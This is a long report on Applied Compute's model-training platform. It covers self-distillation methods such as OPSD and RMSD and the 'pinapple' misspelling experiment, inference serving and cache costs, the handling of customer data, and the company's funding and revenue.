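A shop can't assume that the 1.49 slope applies to its own model, though. For another model, Olmo-3-7B, the slope was 0.66, so the same hint would yield only about three points, and that line appears to rest on only three contexts. All the tests used programming problems and models of at most eight billion parameters. It is safer to use the result to rank hints before paying for a training run.

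If a hint works in the prompt, the shop should also ask why it needs to train the model instead of leaving the hint there. Fifty rules of 40 tokens each add 2,000 tokens to the prompt. If the agent handles a thousand emails a day and rereads the rules at ten steps for each, it processes 20 million extra tokens a day, which would cost about $6 at Kimi K3's price for recently processed input. Training makes more sense if the model ignores rules in a long prompt, or if a reminder works only just before the mistake and nobody can predict when that will be.

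Applied Compute reports several findings about the hints themselves:

- The content matters much more than the wording. Rephrasing the same hint barely changed the update.
- Specific advice beats general encouragement. Telling the model how many attempts remain and which check to run is better than telling it to do better.
- A comment on one turn is much more useful than a comment on the whole trace, even if the latter contains the correct answer.
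- The teacher and student disagree most immediately after the hint, and the disagreement fades from there.

The fading occurs because once the refund letter promises $160, the teacher also has to continue from that promise, so it has less chance to show what it would have done differently. Denton's team uses a judge model to choose where to insert each hint and trains only on the next turn or the few after it. Zhao and colleagues found, by contrast, that training on longer answers helped in mathematics. But their hint was a full worked solution, which applies to every line of an answer, while a rule about damaged tables applies to one decision.

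Applied Compute hasn't published numbers for most of these findings, but it has for the related question of whether to give every attempt the same hint. A customer's programming agent had to write hyperlinks in an unusual format. Rewarding the right format or fine-tuning on traces with correct links had made the agent worse at programming. The team then let the agent finish each task and wrote a hint showing how it had formatted its links and how it should format them next time. Correct links rose from about 15% to around 80%. A fixed reminder about the format also helped, but far less. Denton didn't say whether the new method avoided the decline in programming that had ruled out the other two.

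It also helps to focus on failed attempts. Apple's *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* found that the teacher's guidance is much more reliable on these than on successful attempts, where it tends to be noisy. It also found that the best context depends on the model and the task, so hints that worked for one customer may not suit the next.

### Training on five tokens

In the airline example, most of the disagreement between teacher and student was about style. Ordinary OPSD trains on all of it. Relevance-masked self-distillation (RMSD), Applied Compute's version, is meant to train only on the relevant part. *Bringing Capabilities in Distribution via Relevance-Masked Self-Distillation* (Feng and Vaid, 2026) describes two filters for this.

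The first filter picks the 20 positions in the answer where the teacher's and student's log-probabilities differ most. These include nearly all the tokens that matter, along with many that don't. The second filter is a judge, which can be a small language model such as GPT-5 mini. It takes the prompt, the hinted prompt, the answer and the 20 positions, and selects up to five positions that are most relevant to the behaviour the hint describes. Training uses only the selected positions, which make up at most 1% of a 500-token answer.

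*Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, a paper from outside Applied Compute, also found substantial noise in teachers' feedback, which supports the reason for filtering. It attributes most of the improvement from ordinary on-policy distillation to making unlikely tokens even less likely. But a long agent trace may contain more than 20 large differences of style, which would push the important token off the filtered list before the judge sees it. Feng and Vaid say they don't yet know whether each new task needs different limits, or how much the results depend on the choice of judge.

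### The "pinapple" experiment

Feng and Vaid tested RMSD by teaching Qwen3-4B to misspell "pineapple" as "pinapple". The misspelling represents a company's private file format, since a model would almost never produce either on its own. They wrote 1,000 questions about tropical food and eight wordings of the hint, which made 8,000 training tasks. Their example hint is an instruction to the teacher to feature the fruit in its answer and always misspell it.

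The team ran OPSD and RMSD for 300 steps each with the original model as the teacher. OPSD stopped improving within 150 steps and RMSD within 90. By then, the models used only the misspelling in 43% of answers with OPSD and 47% with RMSD. Although RMSD needed fewer steps, it saved only about 5% in time because of the calls to the judge. The team then made each trained student the new teacher and continued for another 30 steps.

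For comparison, the team fine-tuned the same model on answers by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small closed model, after replacing every "pineapple" with "pinapple". In an appendix, they repeated this with Qwen3-4B's own answers, edited the same way. The table gives the final scores on a scale of 0 to 1.

| Measure | Before training | SFT on Haiku's answers | SFT on its own edited answers | OPSD | RMSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
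| Uses the misspelling at least once | 0.000 | 0.700 | 0.850 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Uses only the misspelling | 0.000 | 0.670 | 0.840 | 0.480 | 0.740 |
| Leaves the fruit out of unrelated answers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.650 | 0.935 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.933 | 0.895 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.940 |
| DAPO (harder mathematics) | 0.166 | 0.125 | 0.145 | 0.137 | 0.145 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad exam) | 0.556 | 0.574 | 0.562 | 0.582 | 0.558 |
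| SuperGPQA (graduate-level exam) | 0.342 | 0.312 | 0.332 | 0.326 | 0.341 |

RMSD clearly did better than ordinary OPSD here. After the change of teacher, the OPSD model mentioned pineapple in 35% of its answers to questions unrelated to food. The hint is a likely cause, because it told the teacher to mention the fruit as well as to misspell it, and the student may have learned the first instruction too broadly. RMSD reduced the problem but didn't remove it. A company that tries this should write hints that ask for only one thing.

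Feng and Vaid conclude that RMSD has "the highest ceiling" of the methods. Their results support this over OPSD and fine-tuning on Haiku's answers, but not over fine-tuning on the model's own edited answers. The model trained on its own edited answers scored 0.840 on exclusive use, compared with 0.740 for RMSD, and never mentioned pineapple out of place. The two methods were about equal on the four general exams, with average scores 0.7 and 0.3 percentage points below the original model's. Fine-tuning on Haiku's answers lowered the average by 2.3 points.

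The models also differed in how consistently they used the misspelling. Among answers that contained it, the model trained on its own edited answers used it throughout 99% of the time (0.840 ÷ 0.850), whereas the RMSD model mixed the two spellings in about a quarter of its answers. Feng and Vaid attribute the mixing to the teacher, which sometimes wrote "pineapple" despite the hint. A model that follows a file format in only some lines may be of little use.

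Feng and Vaid report this comparison but call it mostly a thought experiment, because companies can rarely get training examples so close to a model's own writing. That is true when a lawyer objects to an argument, since replacing a word won't fix it. It's less convincing for formats, because a short script could rewrite the hyperlinks in an agent's old answers. Sallade and Scharfstein also list accepted edits and corrected tool calls among the feedback that production systems already generate. A customer with such data should try fine-tuning on it before paying for anything more elaborate. The hyperlink project is some evidence against this, since fine-tuning on correct traces made that agent worse at programming, but Denton didn't say whether the traces were the agent's own.

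The team also tried reinforcement learning with the hint in the model's instructions, because the model never earned a reward without one. Once they removed the hint, the training had no effect on the scores. With the hint in place, the model did much worse at keeping pineapple out of unrelated answers.

These results come from one toy task and one four-billion-parameter model. Feng and Vaid don't give margins of error or say how many times they ran each method, so the difference between 0.740 and 0.840 could partly be luck. They often saw the model collapse when they updated the teacher too frequently, and they call their evidence that RMSD works on other tasks preliminary. The hyperlink result is closer to a customer's work, but Denton didn't say whether it used RMSD.

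### What the student really learns

In their original experiments, Zhao and colleagues used OPSD to train Qwen3 models on up to 30,000 mathematics problems, with a worked solution as the hint. OPSD modestly improved the eight-billion-parameter model, raising its average score on four competitions from 50.0% to 52.2%, compared with 51.3% for reinforcement learning and 50.0% for supervised fine-tuning. Its larger advantage was efficiency. It matched reinforcement learning while generating 8 to 12 times fewer tokens, because it needed one short attempt per problem instead of eight long ones. On the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, OPSD scored slightly below reinforcement learning.

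For each method they reported the best of up to 15 checkpoints, which slightly inflates all the scores. They also disclosed that they had accidentally given the teacher, but not the student, a prompt in the format that makes Qwen3 reason at length before answering. The student might therefore have learned from the format as well as from the solutions.

Shrestha and Tessier (2026) tested that possibility in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*. They trained Qwen3-8B with its long reasoning switched off and varied the information given to the teacher. Before training, the model averaged 35.6% on four mathematics tests. The average rose to 59.5% when the teacher was given the correct solution, and to 67.6% when it was given the solution to a different problem. When the teacher used long reasoning, the student reached 59.4% if the teacher was given the solution and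 60.3% if it was not.

So the correct solution can't explain most of the gain. The student may have recovered a way of reasoning that the model already had. Zhao and colleagues' figures also support this. Their untrained Qwen3-8B, apparently with long reasoning on, scored 75.2% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, while Shrestha and Tessier's best student scored 71.9%. The two teams used different test settings, but turning on long reasoning seems to have raised the score at least as much as the training did.

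Shrestha and Tessier are cautious about the cause because they measured similar changes in the student's predictions when they substituted material from other problems. They also ran each condition only once, on small models. The correct solution did help for some models and datasets.

Their doubt applies less to a private format, because Qwen3-4B never wrote "pinapple" in its answers before training and so had no old habit to recover. For a general aim such as fewer failed tool calls, recovery of an old habit is a serious possibility. The shop can test for it by training a second model with the hints shuffled, so that a comment about a scratched table goes with an email about a late delivery. If that model improves just as much, the clerks' comments didn't cause the improvement.

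In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found a more damaging failure. They used OPSD to train Qwen3-VL-8B, which handles images and text, with worked solutions as hints. Accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then fell. Meanwhile, the model increasingly referred to a "reference solution" that it couldn't see. In one answer, it reached a result, wrote that the reference solution gave a different result, and began to question its calculation.

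They explain this by splitting the OPSD loss into two parts:

OPSD loss = part the student can reduce + information in the hint that the student can't know

Suppose the model cannot tell two equally common kinds of refund email apart. The hint gives the right amount as $140 for one kind and $160 for the other, and the teacher is 90% sure of whichever amount it sees. Without the hint, the student can do no better than assign 50% to each amount. In the version of the loss that Yang and colleagues analyse, this leaves 0.37 nats that training cannot remove. Training on each email still moves the student toward that email's amount, so over many steps the student may start to link the amounts to incidental differences in wording, as if these revealed the hint.

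This suggests that a hint is safer when it states a general policy, such as subtracting agreed damage, than when it gives the answer to one case. A general policy is the same for every email and leaves little to guess. Applied Compute's published examples are mostly of the safer kind (a tool's required inputs, a deadline, a link format), and Denton criticizes research that assumes each task has a perfect answer available. However, He and colleagues used correct solutions from other attempts as hints and saw steady improvement over 50 steps, so hints that give the answer can work in some settings. Their teacher changed gradually with the student, and their tasks were different.

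Training on fewer tokens may not be enough to prevent the leak. Yang and colleagues also tried using only the most likely token at each position. The leak was smallest when they used the student's most likely token, but worse than in ordinary OPSD when they used the teacher's. RMSD instead limits which positions are used, and nobody appears to have published a test of whether it leaks less.

In their own remedy, the grader's reward determines whether training makes an attempt more or less likely, and the hinted model only adjusts how much each token counts, by at most 20% either way. The hint's influence fades to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps. The method averaged 56.2% on five tests, compared with 53.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning, 52.5% for OPSD and 51.5% before training. But it needs repeated attempts and a reliable grader, so it can't help with a refund that the shop has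 already paid.

Another risk is that this kind of training can make models that reason at length check and correct themselves less, as happened in research that Shrestha and Tessier cite. Many of the open models a customer would now choose reason this way. *β-OPSD* calls the method brittle and says that making it work often takes substantial engineering. Researchers were still auditing the method in November 2026, in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*.

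Sallade and Scharfstein describe failures at Applied Compute in which the target behaviour improved within ten training steps but the gains didn't carry over, because the model had memorised a narrow dataset or picked up an unrelated habit from the teacher. The loss curve still looked healthy, which is why AC2 shows the effect of each hint token by token. The shop should also set aside new damage cases and ordinary emails about other subjects, and test the model on both every few steps, so that it can stop at the best checkpoint instead of the last one.

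### Automatic hints and several teachers

Applied Compute lists two further research posts on its product page, *Scaling On-Policy Self-Distillation with Hint Auto-Optimization* and *Enriching Domain-Specific Post-Training with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*. Both deal with problems that its customers are likely to face.

Writing hints by hand takes a lot of skilled labour, which a company with a few dozen staff can't supply to every customer. The hyperlink project already automated part of the work by fitting a hint to each attempt. A fuller system could propose many hints, measure how much each one improves the model's answers and keep the best. Zhao and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which a program searches for better prompts to refine what the teacher sees. With the forecast described by He and colleagues, the search would take little compute, because the forecast requires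 no training runs.

But a search like that can choose the answer itself as the hint, because that is often the hint that improves the model's answer most. Hints of this kind caused Yang and colleagues' model to cite solutions it couldn't see. A customer should therefore ask how an automatic system stops hints from giving away answers, and whether it scores hints on cases it didn't use to write them.

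Multi-teacher distillation addresses a different problem. If the shop trains its model on refunds and then on delivery questions, the second round can undo some of the first. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), most leading labs now avoid this by training a separate expert model for each subject with reinforcement learning, then distilling all the experts into one student. The student writes its own answers, and the experts provide feedback on each token. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the same procedure and says that the alternatives, such as mixing all the subjects in one reinforcement learning run, are inefficient or lose performance.

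These teachers have different weights from the student but see the same prompt, so the information gap that Yang and colleagues blame for leaks doesn't arise. But someone must first train each expert with its own grader and environment, so the method doesn't help a company that has only stored traces and comments.

A student catches up with some teachers sooner than with others, so a fixed mix of subjects wastes computing on those that have stopped improving. The method in *D^3-MOPD* adjusts the mix during training based on how far the student still is from each teacher, which closed most of the performance gap between the student and its teachers. One well-trained refund model is probably enough for the furniture shop. A law firm that wants one model for contracts, tax and litigation has more reason to pay for several teachers, and should check the merged model against each of them separately.

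## Serving the trained model and collecting its traffic

When the furniture shop has a checkpoint that passes its tests, its refund software needs an endpoint, an address where it can send emails to the model. One or more copies of the model (replicas) run on GPUs behind the endpoint, and serving software divides the requests among them.

### From checkpoint to live model

Applied Compute says a customer can deploy a checkpoint on dedicated capacity within minutes of a training run finishing. AC2 then adds replicas when traffic rises and removes them when it falls. The company's home page advertises replicas that start in seconds. That is plausible for a small model, but loading Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights in ten seconds would require moving 140 gigabytes a second. For a model that size, the company presumably keeps machines on standby with the weights already loaded, which adds to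 the cost of serving it.

A new checkpoint can go behind the same endpoint, so the shop doesn't have to change its software, access rules or monitoring. But the agent's behaviour can then change overnight, so the shop should record which checkpoint answered each email. Otherwise a clerk who finds several wrong refunds on Thursday can't tell whether Wednesday's new model caused them.

AC2 includes monitoring and A/B tests of new versions. Applied Compute doesn't explain on its home page, on its product page or in the August announcement how a customer returns to an earlier version. The shop could presumably redeploy the old checkpoint behind the same endpoint, but it should practise this before it needs to. Together AI, a rival, quotes a customer who can try a new model on a small share of live traffic and automatically return to the old one if key measurements get worse. Cursor, which makes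 a programming tool and also uses Together AI, runs its own tests on each candidate, then an A/B test on live traffic, before switching over.

Automatic checks quickly catch crashes and failed tool calls, but bad judgement takes longer to find. If the old model gets 2% of refunds wrong and the new one gets 4% wrong, clerks would have to check about 800 of the new model's decisions to detect the difference reliably. That would take about eight days if the new model handles a random tenth of the shop's thousand daily emails.

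Applied Compute promises 99.9% uptime, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. That would delay about 30 of the shop's emails, which hardly matters for refunds. Outages matter more to Decagon, a customer whose agents talk to people live. A buyer may also want to ask whether a very slow reply counts as downtime.

The 99.9% promise is worth little to the shop unless the contract includes it and states what Applied Compute owes if it misses. The company's product page offers service-level agreements to embedded customers but doesn't give their terms. Its *Terms of Service* (2025), still on its site in June 2026, makes "no guarantees of uptime or reliability", limits the company's liability to what the customer paid in the 12 months before the incident, and excludes lost revenue. Those terms are older than AC2, and large customers probably negotiate their own.

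### Delay, throughput and cost

A model answers a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes the whole input, many tokens at a time. In decoding, it writes the reply one token at a time. For each new token, the GPUs read the active weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Replies generated at the same time can share much of that reading, so each token costs less, but each customer waits longer. NVIDIA's *AI Inference* describes this as the fundamental trade-off in serving.

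Suppose a machine with eight GPUs rents for $40 an hour (the figures are illustrative).

| Requests at once | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total | Time for a 250-token reply | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60 | 480 | 4 seconds | about $23 |
| 48 | 25 | 1,200 | 10 seconds | about $9 |

The refund desk should choose the second setting because nobody is watching the screen. Cognition's bug checker needs a setting closer to the first. Applied Compute says it tunes each deployment to the customer's needs.

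For a small customer, idle time matters more than either setting. The machine costs $960 a day whether or not it is busy, or 96 cents for each of the shop's thousand daily emails. The shop could save up its emails and run the machine for an hour or two a day, or use Applied Compute's serverless option, if that charges only for use, as serverless products usually do.

Speculative decoding makes replies faster without changing what the model is likely to write. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. The large model keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects, then adds one token of its own. If it accepts each guess with probability *a*, and the draft model makes *k* guesses, the average number of tokens per pass is

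(1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) ÷ (1 − *a*)

With four guesses and an 80% chance of accepting each, each pass by the large model produces 3.36 tokens on average instead of one. If making the guesses takes a fifth as long as that pass, the reply arrives 2.8 times as fast (3.36 ÷ 1.2). If the chance of acceptance falls to 50%, the reply arrives only 1.6 times as fast.

The calculation assumes that checking five tokens takes no longer than writing one. This is roughly true when the GPUs have spare computing capacity, but a busy server has less of it, so the speed-up shrinks. Training can also shrink the speed-up, because a draft model built for the original open model may predict poorly once the large model has learned a company's own formats. The shop should ask whether Applied Compute updates the draft model with each checkpoint. The company advertises speculative decoding but hasn't published any speeds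 for it.

The draft model also takes up memory. When Together AI tested Kimi K2.5 with EAGLE, a form of speculative decoding, the serving engine SGLang ran out of memory on four Nvidia B200 GPUs and needed eight. Together AI was promoting its own engine, but the draft model's memory use still matters.

### Why agents strain the cache

When a model processes a token, its attention layers compute two lists of numbers for it, called a key and a value. When the model processes later tokens, it uses the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and the values to draw information from them. Adding text at the end doesn't change the earlier keys and values, so the server can store them in a key–value cache. If the next request begins with the same text, the server only has to process the new part.

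Suppose the refund agent starts with a 10,000-token prompt containing the policy, the tool descriptions and the email. It sends 20 requests to the model. The model writes 250 tokens each time, and a tool adds 1,000 more before the next request. Each request contains the whole history, so without a cache the server processes

20 × 10,000 + 1,250 × (0 + 1 + … + 19) = 437,500 input tokens

With full reuse, it processes the prompt once and then only the additions:

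10,000 + 19 × 1,250 = 33,750 input tokens

A good server can also skip reprocessing the model's own 250 tokens, because it calculated most of their keys and values while generating them. That leaves about 29,000 tokens to process. At Moonshot's prices for Kimi K3, the input would cost about $1.31 without reuse and $0.21 with it.

Real systems fall between full reuse and none. UW SyFI's *TraceLab* (2026), a University of Washington study of Claude Code and Codex sessions, found that servers process each new token about five times on average. In the refund example, the average would be one with full reuse and 13 without any.

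For Kimi K3, the cache takes up about 27 kilobytes per token on each GPU, according to LMSYS. The refund conversation ends at 34,000 tokens, so it uses 0.9 gigabytes on each GPU. On a machine with eight B300s, the weights use about 175 of each GPU's 270 gigabytes. The remaining 95 gigabytes can hold at most about 100 such conversations, but only 17 with histories of 200,000 tokens.

K3 also saves memory. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), most of the model's layers keep a fixed-size summary of the text instead of a cache that grows with it. Older models such as DeepSeek R1 run out of memory sooner because every layer's cache grows.

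Agents also spend time waiting for tools. While the refund agent waits for the order system, its cache takes up memory that another conversation could use. The server can keep the cache or delete (evict) it. If it evicts the cache just before the 15th request, it has to process 27,500 tokens instead of 1,000.

### Applied Compute's inference benchmark

Most serving benchmarks send single requests of fixed length, such as 1,000 tokens in and 8,000 out, so they don't measure how well a server handles agent workloads. In April 2026, Applied Compute published a benchmark that replays recorded agent sessions. *Benchmarking Inference Engines on Agentic Workloads* (Patel and Li, 2026) describes the benchmark and its three workloads.

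| Workload | What the agent does | Tool turns per trace | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Fixes bugs from SWE-bench Verified | About 20 on average | Smaller prompts, shorter final answers, some very slow tools |
| Code questions | Searches a code repository for answers | Up to 200 | The widest range of turns |
| Office work | Edits documents, spreadsheets and slides | About 41 on average | Prompts averaging 8,900 tokens, larger tool outputs, much longer final answers |

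Patel and Li also give typical figures from more than a hundred of the company's training runs. Prompts are around 10,000 tokens, and each turn adds 200 to 300 tokens from the model and about 500 from tools. After 20 turns, a trace is therefore about 25,000 tokens long. The refund example's 1,000 tokens of tool output are twice the typical amount, but some outputs are tens of thousands of tokens long. Tools usually return results in about a second, though a few take minutes.

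The company calls these production workloads, but the typical figures come from training runs and the coding tasks come from a public benchmark, so these workloads may differ from those of customers' live agents.

Patel and Li replayed the workloads on DeepSeek R1, using the engines vLLM and SGLang. They ran the model in an eight-bit format on eight GPUs, with between 8 and 48 traces running at once, and tested each setting for two hours. They left out the first 20% of each run because conversations are short at the start, which would have made the results look better. They don't name the GPUs, but R1's 671 billion weights would take up about 84 gigabytes on each, too much for the common 80-gigabyte GPUs.

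The two engines performed about equally well, and both lost throughput when too many traces ran at once. Memory filled up, so the engines evicted caches and had to process the same histories again. The GPUs stayed busy but spent more time repeating work and less time generating new tokens. Patel and Li therefore judge an engine by the tokens it generates per GPU, because GPU utilization includes the repeated work. They chart the throughput but don't state the numbers in the text.

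They also found that repeatedly replaying one average trace overestimates throughput on the office workload by 10% to 20%, because long requests use disproportionately more resources than short ones and uneven requests are harder to schedule. The shop should therefore test a server with its own recorded emails, including the longest, and measure how long the slowest 1% of requests take to finish.

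The benchmark has limits as a comparison of engines. Patel and Li mostly used default settings, and they left one optimisation out of SGLang because of a software error. They link to the replay program, which has fewer than 1,000 lines of Python, and to the three workload files, so others can repeat the test on newer systems. They didn't compare AC2's own serving stack with a rival's, so the results don't show whether Applied Compute serves models faster or more cheaply than anyone else.

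Other developers have since made progress on the memory problem. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, built a similar benchmark called AgentX from the Claude Code sessions of users who opted in. *AgentX industry impact · Inference engine* reports that moving part of the cache to main memory, a remedy Patel and Li had suggested, raised vLLM's output by 81.7% and cut the average delay by 46.6%. AgentX requests are also much longer than Applied Compute's, with a median of 142,000 input tokens, so Applied Compute's workloads may already be less demanding than those of some coding agents.

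### A trillion tokens a day

Applied Compute says it was handling more than one trillion tokens a day by November 2026, or about 11.6 million a second. It doesn't appear to have said whether the figure includes input read from a cache, which greatly affects the total.

The table divides a trillion tokens in two ways, assuming cached input counts toward the total. The first uses the refund example with full reuse, and the second uses a sample request from SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology*.

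| Tokens a day | Refund example | AgentX request |
|---|---|---|
| Input from the cache | 923 billion | 992 billion |
| Newly processed input | 66 billion | 7 billion |
| Output | 11 billion | 1.6 billion |

The company probably counts cached input. A trillion tokens would then be about 2.3 million conversations like the shop's each day, rather than about 29 million, which is a lot for a company with eleven named customers. Its revenue also suggests that cached input is counted. At $100 million a year, a trillion tokens a day would bring in about 27 cents per million, slightly less than Moonshot charges for cached input, and some of that revenue comes from training and consulting.

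Processing a trillion tokens a day, counted this way, may not require many GPUs. vLLM (2026) reports up to 130,000 total tokens per second per GPU with DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX, a rate that almost certainly includes cached input. At that rate, 89 GPUs could handle the load. A real service would need many more, since traffic is uneven and few deployments reach the best published rate.

The volume isn't unusual either. The investment site I/O Fund puts Fireworks at 40 trillion tokens a day in July 2026, though Fireworks may count differently. To judge how much work Applied Compute does, an investor would need separate figures for output, new input and cached input, and would need to know whether the total includes tokens from training runs.

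### Turning traffic into training data

Applied Compute says on its product page that the traffic a checkpoint serves "comes back as your next training set". Someone still has to choose which traces to use. The shop might start with refunds that clerks overruled, failed tool calls and customers who wrote back. It would then remove private details, add the clerk's comment or the outcome, and turn each trace into a new training task, a hint for self-distillation or a test case. Emails about the same order should stay together, in either training or testing, so the shop doesn't test the model on a dispute it was trained on.

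A model that learns only from complaints could become steadily more generous with refunds, because a customer who gets $140 instead of $160 will write back, but one who is refunded too much probably won't. The shop therefore needs clerks to check a random sample of all refunds, including those nobody complained about.

Applied Compute also offers to connect a live endpoint to training, so that the model changes as feedback arrives. This could suit a product with millions of quick, reliable signals, such as whether a programmer accepts a suggestion. It is risky for refunds, because customers could push the model toward larger payments by complaining often enough. Continuous training also leaves less time to test each version. The shop's policy rarely changes, so a new checkpoint every few weeks would be enough.

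### What to settle before collecting traces

The shop's customers wrote to get their money back and may not expect their emails to train a model. Before it stores any traces, the shop should check whether its privacy notice and the law allow this use. Applied Compute says its own customers decide what data is used for training and can opt out at any time, which suggests that training may be on by default. The shop should check the setting before the first email arrives, because opting out later wouldn't remove what the model has already learned.

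Applied Compute's *Privacy Policy* (2026), updated in September, leaves most of these questions to private contracts. Each customer's agreement and a data processing agreement, which the company doesn't appear to have published, cover traces, datasets, graders and checkpoints. The policy sets no retention period for traces, so the shop should choose one. It should also record which traces went into each checkpoint. If one of its own customers then asks it to delete an email, it can find the models trained on that email and decide whether to retrain them from an earlier checkpoint.

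The policy also says that customer agreements restrict sensitive data. The shop could easily break those restrictions by accident, since a refund email might include bank details or mention the buyer's illness. The shop should filter out such details before it sends or stores the email. Replacing names, dates and order numbers with consistent invented ones works better than deleting them all, because the trace may not make sense without them.

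Applied Compute says it doesn't use one customer's content "in identifiable form" to train models for anyone else. It may use aggregated or de-identified information derived from that content if the customer's agreement allows it. In one fairly harmless published example, the company shares workload statistics with Nvidia, such as the number of turns and the length of outputs. A customer with a direct competitor on the platform may want to ask whether the exception also covers rewritten traces, hints or grading criteria.

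A server answers faster when it already has a prompt in its cache. If two customers shared a cache, one could time the server's responses to test whether the other had recently sent a particular text. A private cloud avoids this risk if no other customer uses its machines. For serverless customers, the risk depends on whether the company keeps their caches separate.

Under the 2025 terms, customers keep their own data and Applied Compute owns its services "and related data", but the terms don't assign traces to either category. Applied Compute can transfer the agreement freely, while the customer needs consent. With the sale to Palo Alto Networks pending, a customer may want the right to be told about a change of owner and to take its traces if it leaves.

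The shop also has to decide who may approve a new checkpoint. AC2 has role-based access and audit logs, which can enforce a rule and record who followed it, but Applied Compute hasn't published a recommended approval process. A sensible rule would let the engineer who trained the model propose it and the head of the refund desk approve it after seeing the results on the frozen test cases. Ari shouldn't have permission to approve anything. Whoever is on duty should be able to go back to the old checkpoint without waiting for approval.

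## Backers, revenue and the price of the company

If the furniture shop uses Applied Compute's servers to handle refunds, it needs the company to stay in business. Investors have put in about $510 million since 2025, and by November 2026 customers were paying at a rate of more than $100 million a year. The company's costs aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it is profitable.

### The funding rounds

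A post-money valuation includes the cash that investors have just put in, and a pre-money valuation leaves it out.

| Date | Money | Valuation | Named investors | Where the terms come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $20 million | $100 million | Victor Lazarte of Benchmark (lead), Sequoia, Conviction, Hanabi, Definition, Zach Frankel | Press reports |
| 29 October 2025 | $80 million in total, apparently including the first $20 million | About $500 million | Benchmark, Sequoia, Lux, Hanabi, Neo, Definition, Elad Gil, Victor Lazarte, Omri Casspi | The company for the money and investors, press reports for the valuation |
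| 8 April 2026 | $80 million | $1.3 billion post-money | Kleiner Perkins (lead), Elad Gil, Lux, Greenoaks, Neo, Hanabi | The company |
| 2 November 2026 | $350 million | $3.25 billion | Elad Gil (lead), Nvidia, Kleiner Perkins, Lux, Blackstone, Shopify Ventures | The company |

The October figure almost certainly includes the first $20 million. Yash and colleagues wrote that the April round brought total funding to $160 million. That round was $80 million, which leaves $80 million for all earlier funding, so the company probably raised about $60 million of new money in the autumn of 2025. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that acted for Applied Compute, gives the same terms for the April round.

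The two earliest valuations are less certain. Konrad got the $100 million figure from unnamed sources, and neither the founders nor their investors responded to requests for comment. Two of the sources said other investors were already offering to invest at valuations of $200 million and $500 million. That autumn, Palazzolo and Mascarenhas reported in *Ex-OpenAI Trio in Funding Talks at $500 Million Valuation* that the company was negotiating at $500 million. The company didn't disclose a valuation when it announced the funding in October, as SiliconANGLE pointed out, so $500 million may not be the final valuation.

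Konrad also reported that Lazarte was joining the board. His seems to be the only outside board seat anyone has reported. The October announcement lists him separately from Benchmark, so he may also have invested his own money.

Elad Gil, an individual technology investor, took part in the autumn 2025 and April 2026 rounds before leading the November round. Existing investors gain on paper when a new round sets a higher price, so a round led by a new investor would have been a better test of the valuation. But Blackstone and Nvidia also invested at the November price, according to the newsletter *Trend Lines*, and neither is named as an investor in earlier rounds.

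Nvidia is both an investor in Applied Compute and a customer, and it makes the chips that Applied Compute runs on. Some of Nvidia's investment may therefore return to it as spending on computing. A buyer would also want to know how much of Applied Compute's revenue comes from Nvidia, though revenue from a shareholder is still real revenue.

Benchmark and Sequoia, the best-known early backers, aren't among the named investors in April or November. They may still have taken part, since both lists also mention unnamed investors.

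The investors have said little about the numbers behind their decisions. Kleiner Perkins wrote in May that most companies lack the infrastructure, the tools for using their own data and the expertise to keep up with research. It said Applied Compute's customers were using the platform for "mission-critical workloads" rather than experiments. DoorDash's use of the platform for its menus supports this claim for one customer.

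### Revenue and the run rate

Patil gave the first revenue figure on X in November 2025. *Three OpenAI Kids and the Open Source Gold Rush* reports that it was $12.8 million annualised, six months after incorporation. During the talks over the latest round, the technology magazine Open Source For You reported that the figure was about $50 million by August 2026. Applied Compute announced in early November that it had passed $100 million, and Palo Alto Networks' finance chief then repeated that figure to analysts. This makes it more credible than most start-ups' revenue claims, because a buyer would normally examine the accounts before agreeing to pay $4.5 billion.

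These figures are run rates, which companies typically calculate by multiplying their latest month's revenue by 12 (Willison, 2026). If Applied Compute did the same, it took in about $8.3 million in its latest month. Its revenue over the previous 12 months was much lower than its latest run rate, because the business was far smaller for most of that time.

The three figures give a rough estimate of a little under $40 million in actual revenue for the year. If the run rate grew by a constant percentage each month from $12.8 million to $50 million over nine months, it averaged about $27 million, which gives about $20 million of revenue. If it then grew at a faster constant rate to $100 million over three months, it averaged about $72 million, which gives another $18 million.

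A single busy month can also distort a run rate. If a customer pays $2 million for a training project that finishes in October, multiplying October's revenue by 12 adds $24 million to the run rate, although the customer may not buy another project. This matters more for Applied Compute than for a company that sells only subscriptions, because some of its customers pay for training by the project.

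Applied Compute says 40% of its customers use both training and inference. These customers are probably the most valuable, because they keep paying for inference after the training run ends. But the 40% figure doesn't measure their share of revenue. Most of the company's revenue could be fairly steady if they include the largest accounts, but much of it could depend on winning new training projects if they are mainly small teams trying the platform.

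Between the October 2025 launch and November 2026, the number of named customers rose from three to eleven, and the revenue run rate rose nearly eightfold. If the named customers account for all the revenue, the average payment per customer rose from about $4 million a year to about $9 million. There are probably unnamed customers too, which would make the true averages lower.

The run rate quadrupled in the first nine months and then doubled in about three more. AC2 opened to outside teams in late August, which may explain some of the faster growth, especially if customers began serving more of their traffic through it. One large contract could have had the same effect. The $50 million figure may also have been slightly out of date when it appeared in August, in which case the later growth was less sudden.

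### Consulting, computing and profit

Critics on X dismissed the $12.8 million as "consulting in a trench coat", according to *Three OpenAI Kids and the Open Source Gold Rush*. The later figures make that objection less convincing. By late summer the company had about 25 employees and a run rate of $50 million, or about $2 million per employee. Consultancies rarely earn close to that, so customers were probably paying mostly for something other than researchers' time.

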